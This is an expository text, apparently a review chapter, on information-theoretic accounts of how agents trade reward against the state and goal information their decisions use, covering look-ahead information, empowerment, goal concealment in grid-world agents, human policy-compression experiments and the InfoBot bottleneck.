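The 2011 paper used the drop in entropy, H(A) − H(A|w), and no discount. Both versions average to I(W;A) over all states, but the drop in entropy can be negative in a single state. For example, suppose an agent usually goes east nine times out of ten and north otherwise, but in one cell chooses either with equal probability. Its action is less predictable there, so the drop in entropy is −0.53 bit. Adding this to a running total would cancel out information that the agent had already used. The divergence, which is never negative, is 0.74 bit in that cell.

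Minimising look-ahead information for a given utility leads to a policy with one new term:

π(a|w) = p(a) exp(β U(w,a) − γ Σ p(w′|w,a) I_π(w′)) / Z(w)

An action now becomes less likely if it tends to lead to places where the agent will need a lot of information. In the example with two routes, both actions at the start have the same utility, but action 1 leads to the upper route, which requires 4 bits, and action 2 leads to the lower route, which requires none. Without discounting, the new term makes action 1 only 1/2⁴ = 1/16 as likely as action 2, so after one round of the algorithm the agent takes the lower route 16 times out of 17. This makes action 2 more common on average, which raises its probability further, until the agent takes it everywhere.

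Van Dijk and Polani call the method a heuristic. In each round it estimates future costs as if the agent would keep its old policy, as the ordinary algorithm does for utilities. They have no proof that the result is the best possible trade-off, and in one simulation it was slightly worse than the simpler method's.

### Avoiding uncertain ground

In that simulation, an agent crosses a grid of 40 by 17 cells from west to east by jumping north-east, east or south-east. Four paths lead across open water: land in the north, two rows of lily pads in the middle, and land in the south that ends in a strip of water. The agent normally loses 1 point per jump, or 10 if it is in the water. Jumps from land always succeed, but half of those from a lily pad or the water end one cell too far north or south.

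The northern land path and both lily-pad paths are optimal, because an agent can cross on any of them without getting wet. On land the agent usually has several good jumps to choose from, but on the pads only one jump is optimal in each cell, so it has to keep track of its exact position.

An optimal agent used 1.01 bits of state information per jump with the consistent single-step method and 0.76 bit with look-ahead, and performed equally well with both. The single-step agent divided its northern crossings about equally between the land and the nearer lily pads, while the look-ahead agent took the land path whenever it could. The 2011 paper reports almost the same reduction, from about 1.04 to 0.78 bit. It also reports that treating all cells as equally likely gave a misleadingly low figure of 0.86 bit for the original method's optimal policy, which used 1.07 bits over the cells the agent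 actually visited.

The look-ahead agent needs more information in the first five columns, where it must steer towards the right path. A lower average would not help an agent whose working memory or senses can't handle this early peak.

The saving also depends on how well the agent has to perform. It was 25% at the optimum, where expected utility was −19, but fell to about 10% at −22.8 and disappeared at −25. For the lowest values of β, the look-ahead agent needed slightly more information than the single-step agent to reach the same utility. Van Dijk and Polani suggest that the algorithm may have stopped at a local minimum, or that look-ahead information may not fully capture how a local choice affects the overall cost. They add that keeping estimates of future costs would itself take some effort, so an agent that can accept mediocre performance may do better without them.

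### Clearing obstacles

Looking ahead can also lead an agent to change its surroundings. In van Dijk's second simulation, a robot patrols a circular track with three lanes of ten cells each and six obstacles. At every step it moves forward, staying in its lane or changing to the next one, and it can push down an obstacle in the cell ahead as it moves. After each round, a downed obstacle has a 10% chance of coming back up. The robot gets a reward of 1 per round and loses 0.1 if it pushes where no obstacle is standing.

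Going round an obstacle and pushing it down are equally good for the reward, so performance alone gives the robot no reason to clear the track. Van Dijk compared three optimal policies:

| Method | Behaviour | State information per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Wanders between lanes, sometimes pushing | 1.83 |
| Single-step information | Avoids the cells with obstacles | 0.45 |
| Look-ahead information | Clears one lane and drives straight on | 0.13 |

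Looking ahead reduces the information needed from 0.45 to 0.13 bit, or about 71%. Van Dijk gives a saving of 93%, but that is relative to the reward-only policy. Most of that saving comes from minimising information at all, since the reward-only agent picks at random among equally good actions.

A robot can also learn this behaviour from experience. After each step, it adds the information it has just used to its discounted estimate of the look-ahead information for the next state. It then moves its estimate for the current state a fraction of the way towards that sum. In runs of ten million steps, a robot that learned only from rewards pushed more and more often, up to about once every 20 steps. The look-ahead robot soon stopped pushing more often, because pushing was rare and a rare action takes more information to select. Later its estimates began to reflect the benefit of a clear lane,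 and it settled on about two pushes per 100 steps. This is just enough to keep a lane with two obstacles clear, since each obstacle stays down for an average of ten rounds, or 100 steps.

If the obstacles came back up faster, or the robot discounted the future more heavily, clearing them might no longer be worth the information it requires.

### Choosing a route with a memory

In a third example, an agent has two equally short routes to its goal. The upper route requires it to switch between two actions at every step, and the lower route at every second step. Both routes require each action equally often, so an agent without memory has no reason to prefer either. It takes each route half the time and needs 0.875 bit of state information per step.

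Van Dijk then gave the agent the kind of memory described earlier. The agent chooses a new memory state along with each action, and needs only the state information that its previous memory state doesn't provide. When he minimised this information one step at a time, the agent never used its memory, because storing something takes extra information at the current step and reduces the information needed only at later steps.

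With look-ahead and two memory states, the agent took the more predictable upper route 78% of the time and needed 0.7 bit. Each memory state stood for the next action, so on the upper route the agent could alternate between them. With four memory states, the agent needed only 0.23 bit, though its preference for the upper route hardly changed. It could also follow the pattern of the lower route by cycling through the four states, each of which predicted the next two actions.

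An agent that always took the upper route could rely on its memory at almost every step, even with only two memory states. The algorithm may therefore have missed a policy that needs less than 0.7 bit.

Going from two to four memory states doubles the memory's capacity from 1 bit to 2, but the model does not penalize the agent for this capacity or for reading, writing and holding the contents. The figures therefore show how far memory can replace looking at the world, but not whether using memory would lower the total penalty if both were penalized.

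### Counting the environment's response

A related measure, information-to-go, comes from Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* (2011). It also adds up information over the rest of a task, but covers the agent and its environment together. For an agent that has just taken action a in state w, it is

J(w,a) = Σ p(w′|w,a) π(a′|w′) { log [p(w′|w,a)/p̂(w′)] + log [π(a′|w′)/p̂(a′)] + J(w′,a′) }

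where the sum runs over next states and next actions. The hats mark prior expectations. Tishby and Polani give all states the same prior probability and use the resulting average policy as the prior for actions. The first logarithm measures how much the environment's response narrows down the next state. The second measures the information in the agent's next decision.

The measure was tested in a maze where the agent lost 1 point per step. With a low β, the agent wandered almost at random until it happened to reach the goal. As β rose, it took shorter routes, and at the limit it took a shortest route with the least information-to-go.

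Including the environment can make a large difference. In the lily-pad world, a jump from land leads to one particular cell out of 680, so the environment's part is log₂ 680, or 9.4 bits. If errors to the north and south are equally likely, a jump from a pad leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty about where the agent lands, so the environment's part falls to 7.9 bits. Counting this part therefore favours unstable ground, even though crossing such ground requires more information from the agent. Look-ahead information leaves this part out, so it better measures the burden on the agent alone.

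Information-to-go also takes the present action as given, so it leaves out the information needed to choose that action. In the driver's case, it would count all the information needed after the roundabout but not the information needed to choose the right exit. Van Dijk considers this omission important because using less information later often requires using more now. The omission affects the reported amount of information more than the agent's behaviour, since Tishby and Polani's formula for the policy still weights each action by how common it is.

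### Distances for an agent with limited information

If every journey has a cost in information as well as in moves, one can use the combined cost as a measure of distance. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022), in *A space of goals*, study the geometry that results. They define the cost of travelling from w to goal g, which they call free energy, as

F_g(w) = D_g(w)/β + T_g(w)

T_g(w) is the expected number of moves. D_g(w), the decision information, is essentially look-ahead information without a discount. The average habits it uses come only from states the agent passes through before reaching the goal. In the free energy F_g(w), a bit counts as much as a hundredth of a move at β = 100, and as much as ten moves at β = 0.1. Archer and colleagues find the policy with the lowest free energy for every goal, then use F_g(w) as the distance from each starting cell to that goal.

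These distances depend on direction. In a 5-by-5 grid with β = 100, going from the centre to a corner takes 1.42 bits of decision information, and coming back takes 5.42 bits, although both journeys are four moves long. The walls make a corner the easier goal, as in van Dijk's open grid.

To draw a map of an 11 by 11 grid, Archer and colleagues averaged the distances in the two directions between each pair of cells, then placed the cells so that the gaps matched these averages as closely as possible. At β = 100 the map was an ordinary flat grid. As information was penalised more heavily, the corners, which are the cells furthest apart in moves, moved towards one another until the grid looked like a net wrapped around a ball. This result depends on the agent losing only a move when it bumps into a wall. Archer and colleagues expect that a larger penalty for hitting a wall would push the corners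 apart instead.

Archer and colleagues also look for places an agent can visit on the way to somewhere else without adding to the total. On an ordinary shortest path, every cell has this property, because the lengths of the two parts add up to the length of the whole. They call a sequence of states an infodesic if its free energies add up in the same way. Exact infodesics often contain only the start and the goal, so they also accept sequences whose free energies nearly add up. When information counted heavily in the free energy, the corners often appeared as intermediate stops, even for goals near the centre. Archer and colleagues compare this to a walker in fog who deliberately aims to one side of a hut, reaches a fence, and follows it to the door.

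A detour can lower the total free energy. In a 7 by 7 grid with β = 0.01, an agent in a corner has to reach the cell next to it. Going directly has a free energy of 73.9. At this β, information is weighted so heavily that the agent behaves almost identically everywhere, and its usual moves keep it against the walls of the corner. It makes the right move only about 1.6% of the time, so it takes about 60 moves on average to reach the goal. Going by way of the cell diagonally next to the corner, with a separate policy for each leg, lowers the total to 10.92.

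With a true distance, going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly. Free energy therefore isn't a true distance, even if one allows different values in the two directions. The saving arises because the calculation leaves out the information needed to switch between policies. With two policies, the agent may do different things in the same cell on different legs, so it has to know which leg it is on. At β = 0.01, one bit counts as much as 100 moves, so the saving of 63 would disappear if keeping track of the leg took 1 bit over the whole journey.

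All these results come from small grids with predictable moves. Archer and colleagues suggest testing the geometry on people by having them navigate a virtual maze and then estimate distances in it.

### Looking ahead with goal information

The simulations in this section all concern state information. Archer and colleagues compare many goals, but their agent gets a separate policy for each one, and the information it needs to select the policy isn't counted. Van Dijk's definition of relevant goal information covers only a single decision.

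A look-ahead version would have to count how much the agent's goal changes its action at each step, compared with what it usually does in that place:

L(w,g) = Σ π(a|w,g) { log [π(a|w,g)/p(a|w)] + γ Σ p(w′|w,a) L(w′,g) }

The outer sum is over actions and the inner sum is over next states. As with new goal information, the probabilities must come from actual runs, so the habit p(a|w) is an average over the goals the agent has when it arrives at w. The agent needs no goal information in a passage that it enters for only one goal.

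For example, suppose a courier has to make one of two equally likely deliveries. A shared road leads through three gates, and at each gate the courier has to press button 0 for one delivery and button 1 for the other. There are also two side roads without gates, one for each delivery. All the roads are equally long.

| Route | Goal information at the start (bits) | At the gates | Total | New goal information over the run |
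|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared road | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Side roads | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

The courier can join the shared road without consulting the goal, but then has to consult it three times. Without discounting, the look-ahead version favours the side roads, where the courier consults the goal once. Counting only new goal information makes the two options equal, because the second and third gates reveal nothing that the first didn't.

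New goal information would be a poor guide to choosing routes in general. Its sum over a run equals what the run reveals about the goal. If the agent always reaches its goal and has to choose to stay there, its behaviour eventually reveals the whole goal whichever route it takes, so the undiscounted sum is H(G) for every successful policy. By looking ahead, the agent can then save goal information only by needing to reuse the same part of it less often. Whether this is a real saving depends on the agent's working memory. If holding the button number between gates takes no resources, the agent gains nothing from the side roads.

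Archer and colleagues conjecture that the switching cost missing from their work is the information about which subgoal is active, added up over every decision, because their agent has no memory and must check each time. This sum resembles L(w,g), with the active subgoal in place of the goal, and it also counts information each time the agent uses it. They leave the calculation to future work.

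## How saving goal information changes behaviour, and whether organisms do it

An agent uses the least goal information when it does much the same thing whatever its goal is. This becomes clear if I(G;A|W) is written as

I(G;A|W) = Σ p(w,g) Σ π(a|w,g) log [π(a|w,g)/p(a|w)]

where the first sum runs over states and goals and the second over actions. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent does in state w for goal g and its habit there, p(a|w). It is 0 if the two are the same and positive otherwise. To use less goal information, the agent therefore has to make its actions for different goals more alike, as far as the floor on performance allows.

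Van Dijk and his colleagues predict from this that the agent will keep to a few preferred paths, put off choices that rule out goals, and reveal little about its goal to anyone watching.

### Preferred paths

Van Dijk computed how likely an agent is to be in each cell of his world of rooms joined by doorways at a random moment. When the agent follows the optimal policy that uses the least goal information, the cells it visits most form a lattice of lines that run straight towards the doorways. He calls this ritualised behaviour and, comparing the agent with one that picks at random among the optimal moves, attributes the lattice to saving goal information.

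Such lines arise in the room with a north door and an east door. Suppose every goal is beyond one of the doors, and the agent starts in the south-west. Once it is level with the east door, it can reach that door quickly only by going east, while a step north or east brings it equally close to the north door. Going east for both doors requires no goal information, so the agent follows the east door's row until it is directly below the north door. If it reaches the north door's column first, it goes up that column for the same reason, to the point where the two lines cross.

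An agent that saves goal information and starts three cells west and three cells south of the crossing point always takes a shortest path through that point. An agent that starts in the same cell, heads for the north door and tosses a fair coin whenever two moves are equally good also takes a shortest path, but it passes through the crossing point only about 66% of the time. It gets there only if three of its first six moves are east.

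Saving goal information doesn't explain every kind of routine. Until the agent reaches one of the two lines, north and east are equally good for every goal, so it has no reason to prefer one route. The measure depends on how the agent's actions in the same place differ between goals, and doing the same thing in neighbouring places doesn't lower it. If someone always takes the left-hand path to the gate, although the right-hand one is just as good for every destination, they must have a reason other than saving goal information.

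The effect also depends on having several equally short routes. A grid has many, but on an open floor the only shortest path is a straight line. Van Dijk accepts that a strictly optimal agent would have no preferred paths there, but replies that animals rarely need to be perfectly optimal. Tolerating a slightly longer path can be enough. Suppose two goals are 10 metres ahead, one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. An agent that walks straight ahead for 5 metres before turning towards its goal covers 10.10 metres instead of 10.05, and needs no information about which goal it has until it turns.

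### Putting off the choice

The agent prefers moves that are optimal for as many goals as possible, which Van Dijk and colleagues call "least commitment", a term from research on automated planning. They argue that this helps if the goal changes along the way, because the agent's earlier moves are more likely to suit the new goal too. They did not measure this benefit, since the goal never changes during a run of their model.

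In the room with two doors, the benefit would depend on when the goal changes. Suppose the agent sets out for the north door, nine moves away, and the goal changes to the east door after six moves. An agent that has put off the choice is at the crossing point, three moves from the east door. An agent that began by going north as far as it could is seven moves away. If the goal changes after nine moves, both agents are in the north doorway and neither has an advantage.

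An agent that saves goal information keeps its options open only if it must also perform well for every goal. In the hall with two doors, suppose the goal is on the left nine times in ten. If the agent is allowed to fail one time in ten, it can always go left, committing itself to the common goals without any information about which goal it has.

Delay can also be dangerous, for example when a driver steers into a corner at the last moment. Van Dijk and colleagues assume that the reward function already includes such risks, so their optimal agent delays only when doing so doesn't lower its utility.

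They compare this behaviour with empowerment, a measure by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of how much control an agent has over what it will observe. In its simplest form, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and the next state:

E(w) = max I(A;W′|w)

The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions in state w. If the outcome of every move is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In the middle of a room, four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and empowerment is 1.58 bits.

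An agent that maximises empowerment moves away from corners even if it has no goal. Maximising empowerment and saving goal information can both keep options open, but they sometimes favour opposite moves, because empowerment depends on everything the agent could do and relevant goal information depends only on what it has to do for the goals in its set. Suppose all the agent's goals are at the end of a dead-end tunnel. The agent can enter without any goal information, because entering is right for every goal. But in the tunnel it can only go forward, go back or stay put, which lowers its empowerment from 2 bits to 1.58, so an agent that maximises empowerment would stay outside.

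### Concealing the goal

Because mutual information is symmetric, an agent that uses little goal information in choosing an action also reveals little about its goal to an observer. Van Dijk and colleagues note that the agent can appear to be hiding its goal, although it has no model of an observer. Van Dijk adds that such an agent may seem anti-social, since agents can benefit from watching what others do. In some models, watching others is enough to produce flocking.

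I(G;A|W) is an average, and a single action can reveal much more, especially when it serves a rare goal. In the hall with two doors, suppose again that the goal is on the left with probability 0.9. The choice of door gives an observer 0.47 bit on average. The observer learns only 0.15 bit if the agent goes left, as expected, but 3.32 bits if it goes right.

How much an observer learns also depends on what they can see. In the building with two floors, an observer who sees the agent take the stairs learns nothing about its goal if they don't know which floor it started from. The observer also has to know how the agent behaves for each goal. Even if the agent conceals its goal on the way, the observer can often identify it once the agent gets there and stays.

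Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to hide or share their goals. Their agent, Alice, maximises her expected reward plus a weighted I(A;G|S) term, where S is the state. A negative weight penalises goal information, which gives the same trade-off as in relevant goal information. A positive weight rewards Alice for making her goal obvious. She trains alone and without a model of Bob, the second agent, who later has to infer her goal by watching her.

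In their first game, the goal is either the top left or the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid, with equal probability. The agent, Alice, gets 1 point for reaching the correct corner and loses 1 for reaching the wrong one. With a weight of −0.025 on goal information, she learned to go up as far as she could without lengthening her route before turning towards her corner. With a weight of +0.025, she usually went sideways at once. This confirms, using a different learning method from van Dijk's, that penalising goal information leads to late commitment.

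Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. When she had been trained on reward alone, his results were in between but closer to those when she shared the goal, so hiding it made more difference than sharing it. Strouse and colleagues trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice. They reported the best Bob in each group of ten, so the figures describe a capable observer.

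Hiding the goal doesn't lengthen Alice's route in this game, but it does in their second game. Each of two doors has its own key, and a master key on a longer route opens both. Alice can pick up only one key. Bob's route to the doors is shorter than Alice's, so he can get there first if he learns early which door is the right one. When Alice wasn't penalised for goal information, she always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every episode. With a weight of −0.25, she learned to use the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then beat or tied with her much less than half the time.

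Alice accepts the longer route because the method trains her to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over future steps, and the reward at each step includes the weighted divergence between her action probabilities and her habit. This is nearly the look-ahead version of goal information in the previous section. The main difference is that Strouse and colleagues calculate her habit in each state by averaging over the goal prior, even if she reaches that state with only some of the goals. Averaged over the goals she does have there, the divergence is smallest when measured from her true habit, so their method can overstate the goal information in her actions.

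They also point out that goal information is an upper bound on what Bob can infer, since he may not be able to use all of it. If it is 0, he can only guess. With two goals, the less uncertain Bob is, the less likely he is to guess wrong, but this relationship is weaker with more goals. Suppose there are four equally likely goals. If Bob learns which of two pairs contains the goal, he has 1 bit and guesses right 50% of the time. If he learns the exact goal in half of the episodes and nothing in the others, he also has 1 bit on average, but guesses right 62.5% of the time. An agent that wants to keep an opponent from guessing its goal should therefore not rely on the number of bits alone.

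Tsitsiklis and Xu earlier derived a trade-off between how long an agent takes to reach a secret goal and how well an adversary can predict that goal. Strouse and colleagues leave open when their method achieves the best possible trade-off. They also compare their method with a very similar one by Teh and colleagues, which keeps the policies for different goals close to a shared policy so that the agent can transfer what it learns from one goal to another. An agent trained this way might conceal its goals as a side effect.

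### The case for parsimony in organisms

These simulations show what happens if an agent saves goal information, but not whether animals are under pressure to do so. In support of the parsimony hypothesis, van Dijk points out that the eye of a resting fly uses about 10% of the animal's energy, and the human brain about 20% of a person's. These figures are for whole organs, so they don't show how much energy an animal uses for one more bit of information about its goal, or whether it saves any by making its actions more alike.

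He also cites species that have lost senses they no longer needed, such as blind cavefish and moths that can't hear. This fits the hypothesis, but an eye could also degenerate in the dark because selection no longer removes mutations that damage it, even if saving energy brought no benefit. Either way, the loss takes many generations and affects the whole organ, so it is only indirect evidence about how much goal information an individual uses in one decision.

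One objection comes from the history of neuroscience. Soon after Shannon's work, Horace Barlow and Fred Attneave predicted that the brain would reduce redundancy in sensory messages, avoiding encoding the same information more than once. Barlow later withdrew this prediction. The brain has many more neurons at its higher levels, which suggests that redundancy increases there, and compressed messages would be unsuitable for many of the brain's tasks.

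Van Dijk replies that redundant information differs from irrelevant information. The parsimony hypothesis predicts that an organism will discard information it doesn't need, not that it will store the rest compactly. He adds that if the brain represents each relevant bit many times, irrelevant bits become a greater burden, which increases the pressure to discard them.

His distinction is sound. If a thousand neurons all represent which door to take, they still carry only 1 bit about the goal. But the number of bits is therefore a poor guide to the energy an animal uses, because a thousand neurons need more energy than ten. His further claim, that redundancy increases the pressure, is plausible if the brain would represent irrelevant bits as redundantly as relevant ones, but he gives no evidence that it would.

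Another objection is that some senses are about as good as physics allows. Van Dijk gives several examples. A single photon can trigger a response in a light-sensitive cell of a toad's eye. A viper's heat-sensing organ responds to temperature differences of 0.003 degrees, and a blindfolded viper can strike within five degrees of the centre of its target. The fly *Ormia ochracea* detects a difference of 1.5 microseconds between a sound's arrival at its two ears. If evolution keeps improving senses until physics sets the limit, saving information would seem to have little influence on them.

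Van Dijk answers that the benefit of a precise sense outweighed the energy it requires in these species, but not in cavefish. This is consistent, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because both sharp senses and lost senses fit it. To find out whether a species is using more information than it needs, one has to measure the benefit and the energy separately.

He has a better argument in his work on the evolution of sensors. A sensor provides at least as much information about the world as the agent uses in its actions, and usually more. In his simulations, even the smallest sensor that allowed optimal behaviour in one task provided two to three times as much information as the actions contained. The extra information often let the agent do well in other tasks, which could then drive the evolution of an even more precise sensor. A sharp sense therefore doesn't show that an animal uses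 a lot of information in each decision, and one has to measure its choices to find out how much it uses.

### Information in people's choices

The most direct evidence comes from research on policy compression, the idea that people with limited mental capacity simplify how their actions depend on the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call the mutual information between state and action "policy complexity". Their theory uses the same trade-off and optimal policy as relevant state information, so it predicts that people will favour the actions they take most often overall.

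They tested this online with 200 people. In each block, participants saw one of three pictures at a time and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys to press. They normally had 2 seconds to respond. Each of the three tasks had two kinds of block, so the same people could be compared under both conditions. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the conditions or keys divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

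| Task | What changed | Main results (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One picture appeared in 60% of trials instead of a third | When people made a mistake on the other two pictures, they favoured the common picture's key (0.25 and 0.15) |
| 2 | One key became right for all three pictures, and two pictures also had a second right key | People favoured the shared key over the second one (0.31 and 0.34), used less state information (0.20) and earned more (0.89) |
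| 3 | The time limit fell from 2 seconds to 1 | People used less state information (0.50), earned less (0.49) and more often pressed the common key when it was wrong (0.32) |

Task 2 is the closest to a choice between equally good routes. Both keys always brought a reward, so an ordinary softmax learner would choose them equally often, as would the working-memory model that Lai and Gershman used for comparison. But people preferred the key that also worked elsewhere. They also took longer to respond when they used more state information, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across the six conditions, as expected if looking up more information takes time.

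People also saved far less information than they could have. In Task 2, someone who pressed the shared key every time would earn the full reward with 0 bits of state information. Participants did use less information, but the reduction was small. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because they first had to discover that one key always worked. Across the tasks, most participants were off the optimal curve, which means they could have earned more with the same amount of information. Lai and Gershman suggest that other habits, such as repeating a recent movement, may also play a part.

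The preference in Task 2 may have another explanation. A person who finds that a key works for one picture may try it on the next, see that it works there too, and stop looking for alternatives. They would then favour the shared key even if they had no limit on how much information they could use. The effect of time pressure in Task 3 is harder to explain this way, because the rewards were the same in both conditions and only the time limit changed.

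Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, add a second limit, on the number of actions a person considers. Earlier studies found that people asked to come up with options tend to think of a few generally good ones, even when these are poor in the present situation. If someone considers only two actions, their choice can contain at most 1 bit of information about the state. In a task with six equally likely states, each with its own best action, that person can choose the best action in at most two of the states.

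Given this limit, a person who falls well below the optimal curve for all the available actions may still be close to the best they could do with the few they consider. Liu and Gershman tested their theory by having people choose among several actions whose rewards depended on the context. They report that people adjusted both the number of actions they considered and their policy complexity, and stayed close to the optimum. This result is more favourable than the 2024 one, but the theory also has an extra quantity to explain people's choices with.

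Researchers have applied the same framework to animals. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report the side. The pattern's contrast varied, and in some blocks of trials correct answers on one side earned a larger reward. The analysis relates the animals' policy complexity to the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, and compares their choices with the optimal curve.

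People don't seem to save information in every situation. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that people sometimes prefer more complex policies in games without an explicit reward, where they appear to seek empowerment. A general theory would have to predict when people simplify their behaviour and when they seek more control.

### Whether anyone has measured goal information

None of these experiments on people or mice measures goal information. The goal was always to earn as much reward as possible, and only the picture or pattern changed. With a single goal, I(G;A|W) is 0, however complicated the behaviour is.

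Van Dijk's theory is about the goal information that a person has to keep in working memory. Someone who goes to the kitchen to make tea, for example, has to remember that aim through a series of actions in different places. In the experiments, participants could see the picture while they chose a key, so they didn't have to remember it. One could still relabel the pictures as goals, since the mathematics doesn't depend on whether a variable describes the outside world or the agent's aim. The experiments would then show that people make their actions more alike across goals, but only for goals they can see as they act.

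Van Dijk cites a finding that people forget information when they walk through a door, and suggests it may be related to the peaks in old goal information around the doorways in his model. The finding is about what people can recall, so it doesn't show how much information about a goal their actions contain.

The room with two doors could be used for a more direct experiment. Participants could see a target at the start of each trial, then walk to it from memory in a virtual building. If they save goal information, they should pass through the crossing point more often than people who choose at random among the shortest routes, and even more often when they also have to remember a list of numbers. In a control condition, all the targets could be beyond the north door. Passing through the crossing point would then save no goal information, so participants who still preferred it would have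 some other reason, such as a liking for the middle of the room.

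## Estimating goal information in neural-network agents

The algorithm for relevant goal information keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state, goal and action, and recalculates every entry each round. For van Dijk's grid world of about 680 cells, with four moves, the table has about 1.8 million entries, which a computer handles easily. But if the state is a camera image, the table becomes too large to use. Even an image of 49 squares, each either black or white, has about 560 trillion versions. An agent will see hardly any of them, and rarely the same one twice, so it can't learn what to do in each one separately.

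A neural network replaces the table with an adjustable function that turns a state and a goal into action probabilities. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so the agent can act in states it hasn't seen. The agent's goal information is still hard to measure, because I(G;A|W) depends on its habit, p(a|w), which averages its action probabilities over all goals. If the goals are written instructions, there are too many to average over, and the programmer may not know how often each one occurs.

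Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, avoid this average by passing the goal through a noisy channel and estimating how much gets through.

### InfoBot's bottleneck

The agent learns to maximise

E[reward] − λ I(G;A|W)

where λ is the weight on goal information. Goyal and colleagues call this weight β, but a high λ saves bits, whereas a high β in the earlier sections favours performance. They also write S for the state. Training works as follows:

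1. An encoder takes the state and the goal and computes a probability distribution over a code, Z, which consists of one or more numbers.
2. The agent draws Z at random from that distribution. This noise limits how precisely Z can represent the goal.
3. A decoder takes the state and Z and computes the action probabilities. It has no other access to the goal.
4. The agent pays a penalty equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed one. The fixed one is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the state and goal.

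If Z is a single number and the encoder's distribution is also normal, with mean m and variance v, the divergence is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v) nats. It is 0 if m is 0 and v is 1. If that holds for every goal, Z is noise and contains no information about the goal. To use its goal, the agent has to change the mean or the variance, and either change raises the divergence above 0. Z therefore resembles the working memory in van Dijk's sketch.

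Penalties at later steps also count, as in look-ahead information. (The paper's formula for the modified reward adds the penalty, but the objective requires subtracting it.)

### Why the estimate is too high

The average divergence is an upper bound on goal information:

I(G;A|W) ≤ I(G;Z|W) ≤ average divergence

The first inequality holds because the decoder chooses the action from the state and Z alone, so the action can't contain more goal information than Z does. The second holds because the average divergence equals I(G;Z|W) plus another divergence, which is never negative. This extra term measures how far the codes in a given state, taken over all goals, are from the fixed distribution. (The main text of *InfoBot* prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the appendix has it right.)

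In the hall with two doors, suppose the encoder draws Z from a normal distribution with variance 0.2. The mean is 0.89 if the goal is on the left and −0.89 if it is on the right. The decoder outputs "left" if Z is positive and "right" otherwise, and this action is correct about 98% of the time.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Goal information in the choice of door | 0.84 |
| Goal information in the code | 0.91 |
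| Average divergence | 1.16 |

The code contains more goal information than the action because a Z far from 0 indicates the goal more reliably than one close to 0, and the decoder does not use this difference. The divergence is higher still because the codes cluster around two values, while the fixed distribution has a single peak between them.

The error can be much larger, since the encoder also takes the state as input. Suppose that in one cell it draws Z with mean 3 and variance 1 for every goal. The divergence in that cell is 4.5 nats, or about 6.5 bits, although the code contains no goal information. Training discourages this excess but may not remove all of it.

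The agent may also use more goal information than its performance requires, which raises the estimate further. A low average divergence therefore shows that an agent can perform this well with little goal information, at least in the states it visits. A high average may result from the task, a wasteful encoding or incomplete training, so it doesn't prove that the agent needs much goal information.

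The variance bound from *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* gives a lower limit. In the example, the agent goes left with probability 0.977 when the goal is on the left and 0.023 when it is on the right, so the action must contain at least 0.66 bits of information about the goal. The divergence gives an upper limit of 1.16 bits, and the true value is 0.84 bits.

### Decision states

Goyal and colleagues use the term "decision state" for a state where the agent departs from what it would do without knowing its goal. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the foot and its goal is at one end of the bar. They argue that every cell in this maze counts as a bottleneck under the usual definitions, but only the junction is a decision state. The idea comes from van Dijk and Polani's work on subgoals, but Goyal and colleagues use these states to guide exploration rather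 than to build options.

They first train an agent with the bottleneck in small worlds. They then freeze the encoder, discard the decoder and train a new agent in larger worlds. In each state, the new agent gets an extra reward proportional to

divergence / √n

where n counts its visits to that state, much as in Şimşek and Barto's novelty score. The first agent lost reward for using goal information, but the second gains reward for going to places where the first agent's encoder would have used it. These are often places where routes to different goals separate, so they are good starting points for exploring.

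This bonus does not measure goal information, because it uses the divergence for a single goal and the bound holds only for the average over goals. The encoder is also frozen, so its code can't change even if it is wasteful in the new worlds.

One set of tests used chains of randomly connected rooms. The agent saw only the nearest cells and got a reward only when it reached a goal in the last room. The encoder had been trained with two rooms. The table shows how often agents with different exploration bonuses reached the goal.

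| Bonus | Three rooms | Five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| For reducing uncertainty about the world (VIME) | 54% | 0% |
| For rarely visited states | 95% | 0% |
| For states the agent fails to predict (curiosity) | 95% | 54% |
| For decision states | 90% | 85% |

The bottleneck also helped without the bonus. In another task, the agent had to find an object in one of eight rooms around a central one. Agents trained in small rooms and were then tested in larger rooms of two sizes. InfoBot succeeded 81% and 61% of the time, compared with 56% and 36% for an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. The same network without the penalty succeeded 44% and 24% of the time, so the improvement came from the penalty. InfoBot kept to the middle of the rooms and went straight from doorway to doorway, a routine that works wherever the object is.

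Goyal and colleagues also tested goals given as written instructions, such as going to the northernmost house. On new maps and instructions, InfoBot scored 0.81 to 0.89 on a normalised measure of reward, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for an older method.

These experiments date from 2019 and report success rates and rewards, not bits. Each grid-world result uses whichever of five λ values gave the most improvement in that environment, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a value chosen in advance.

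### Replacing the goal with an option

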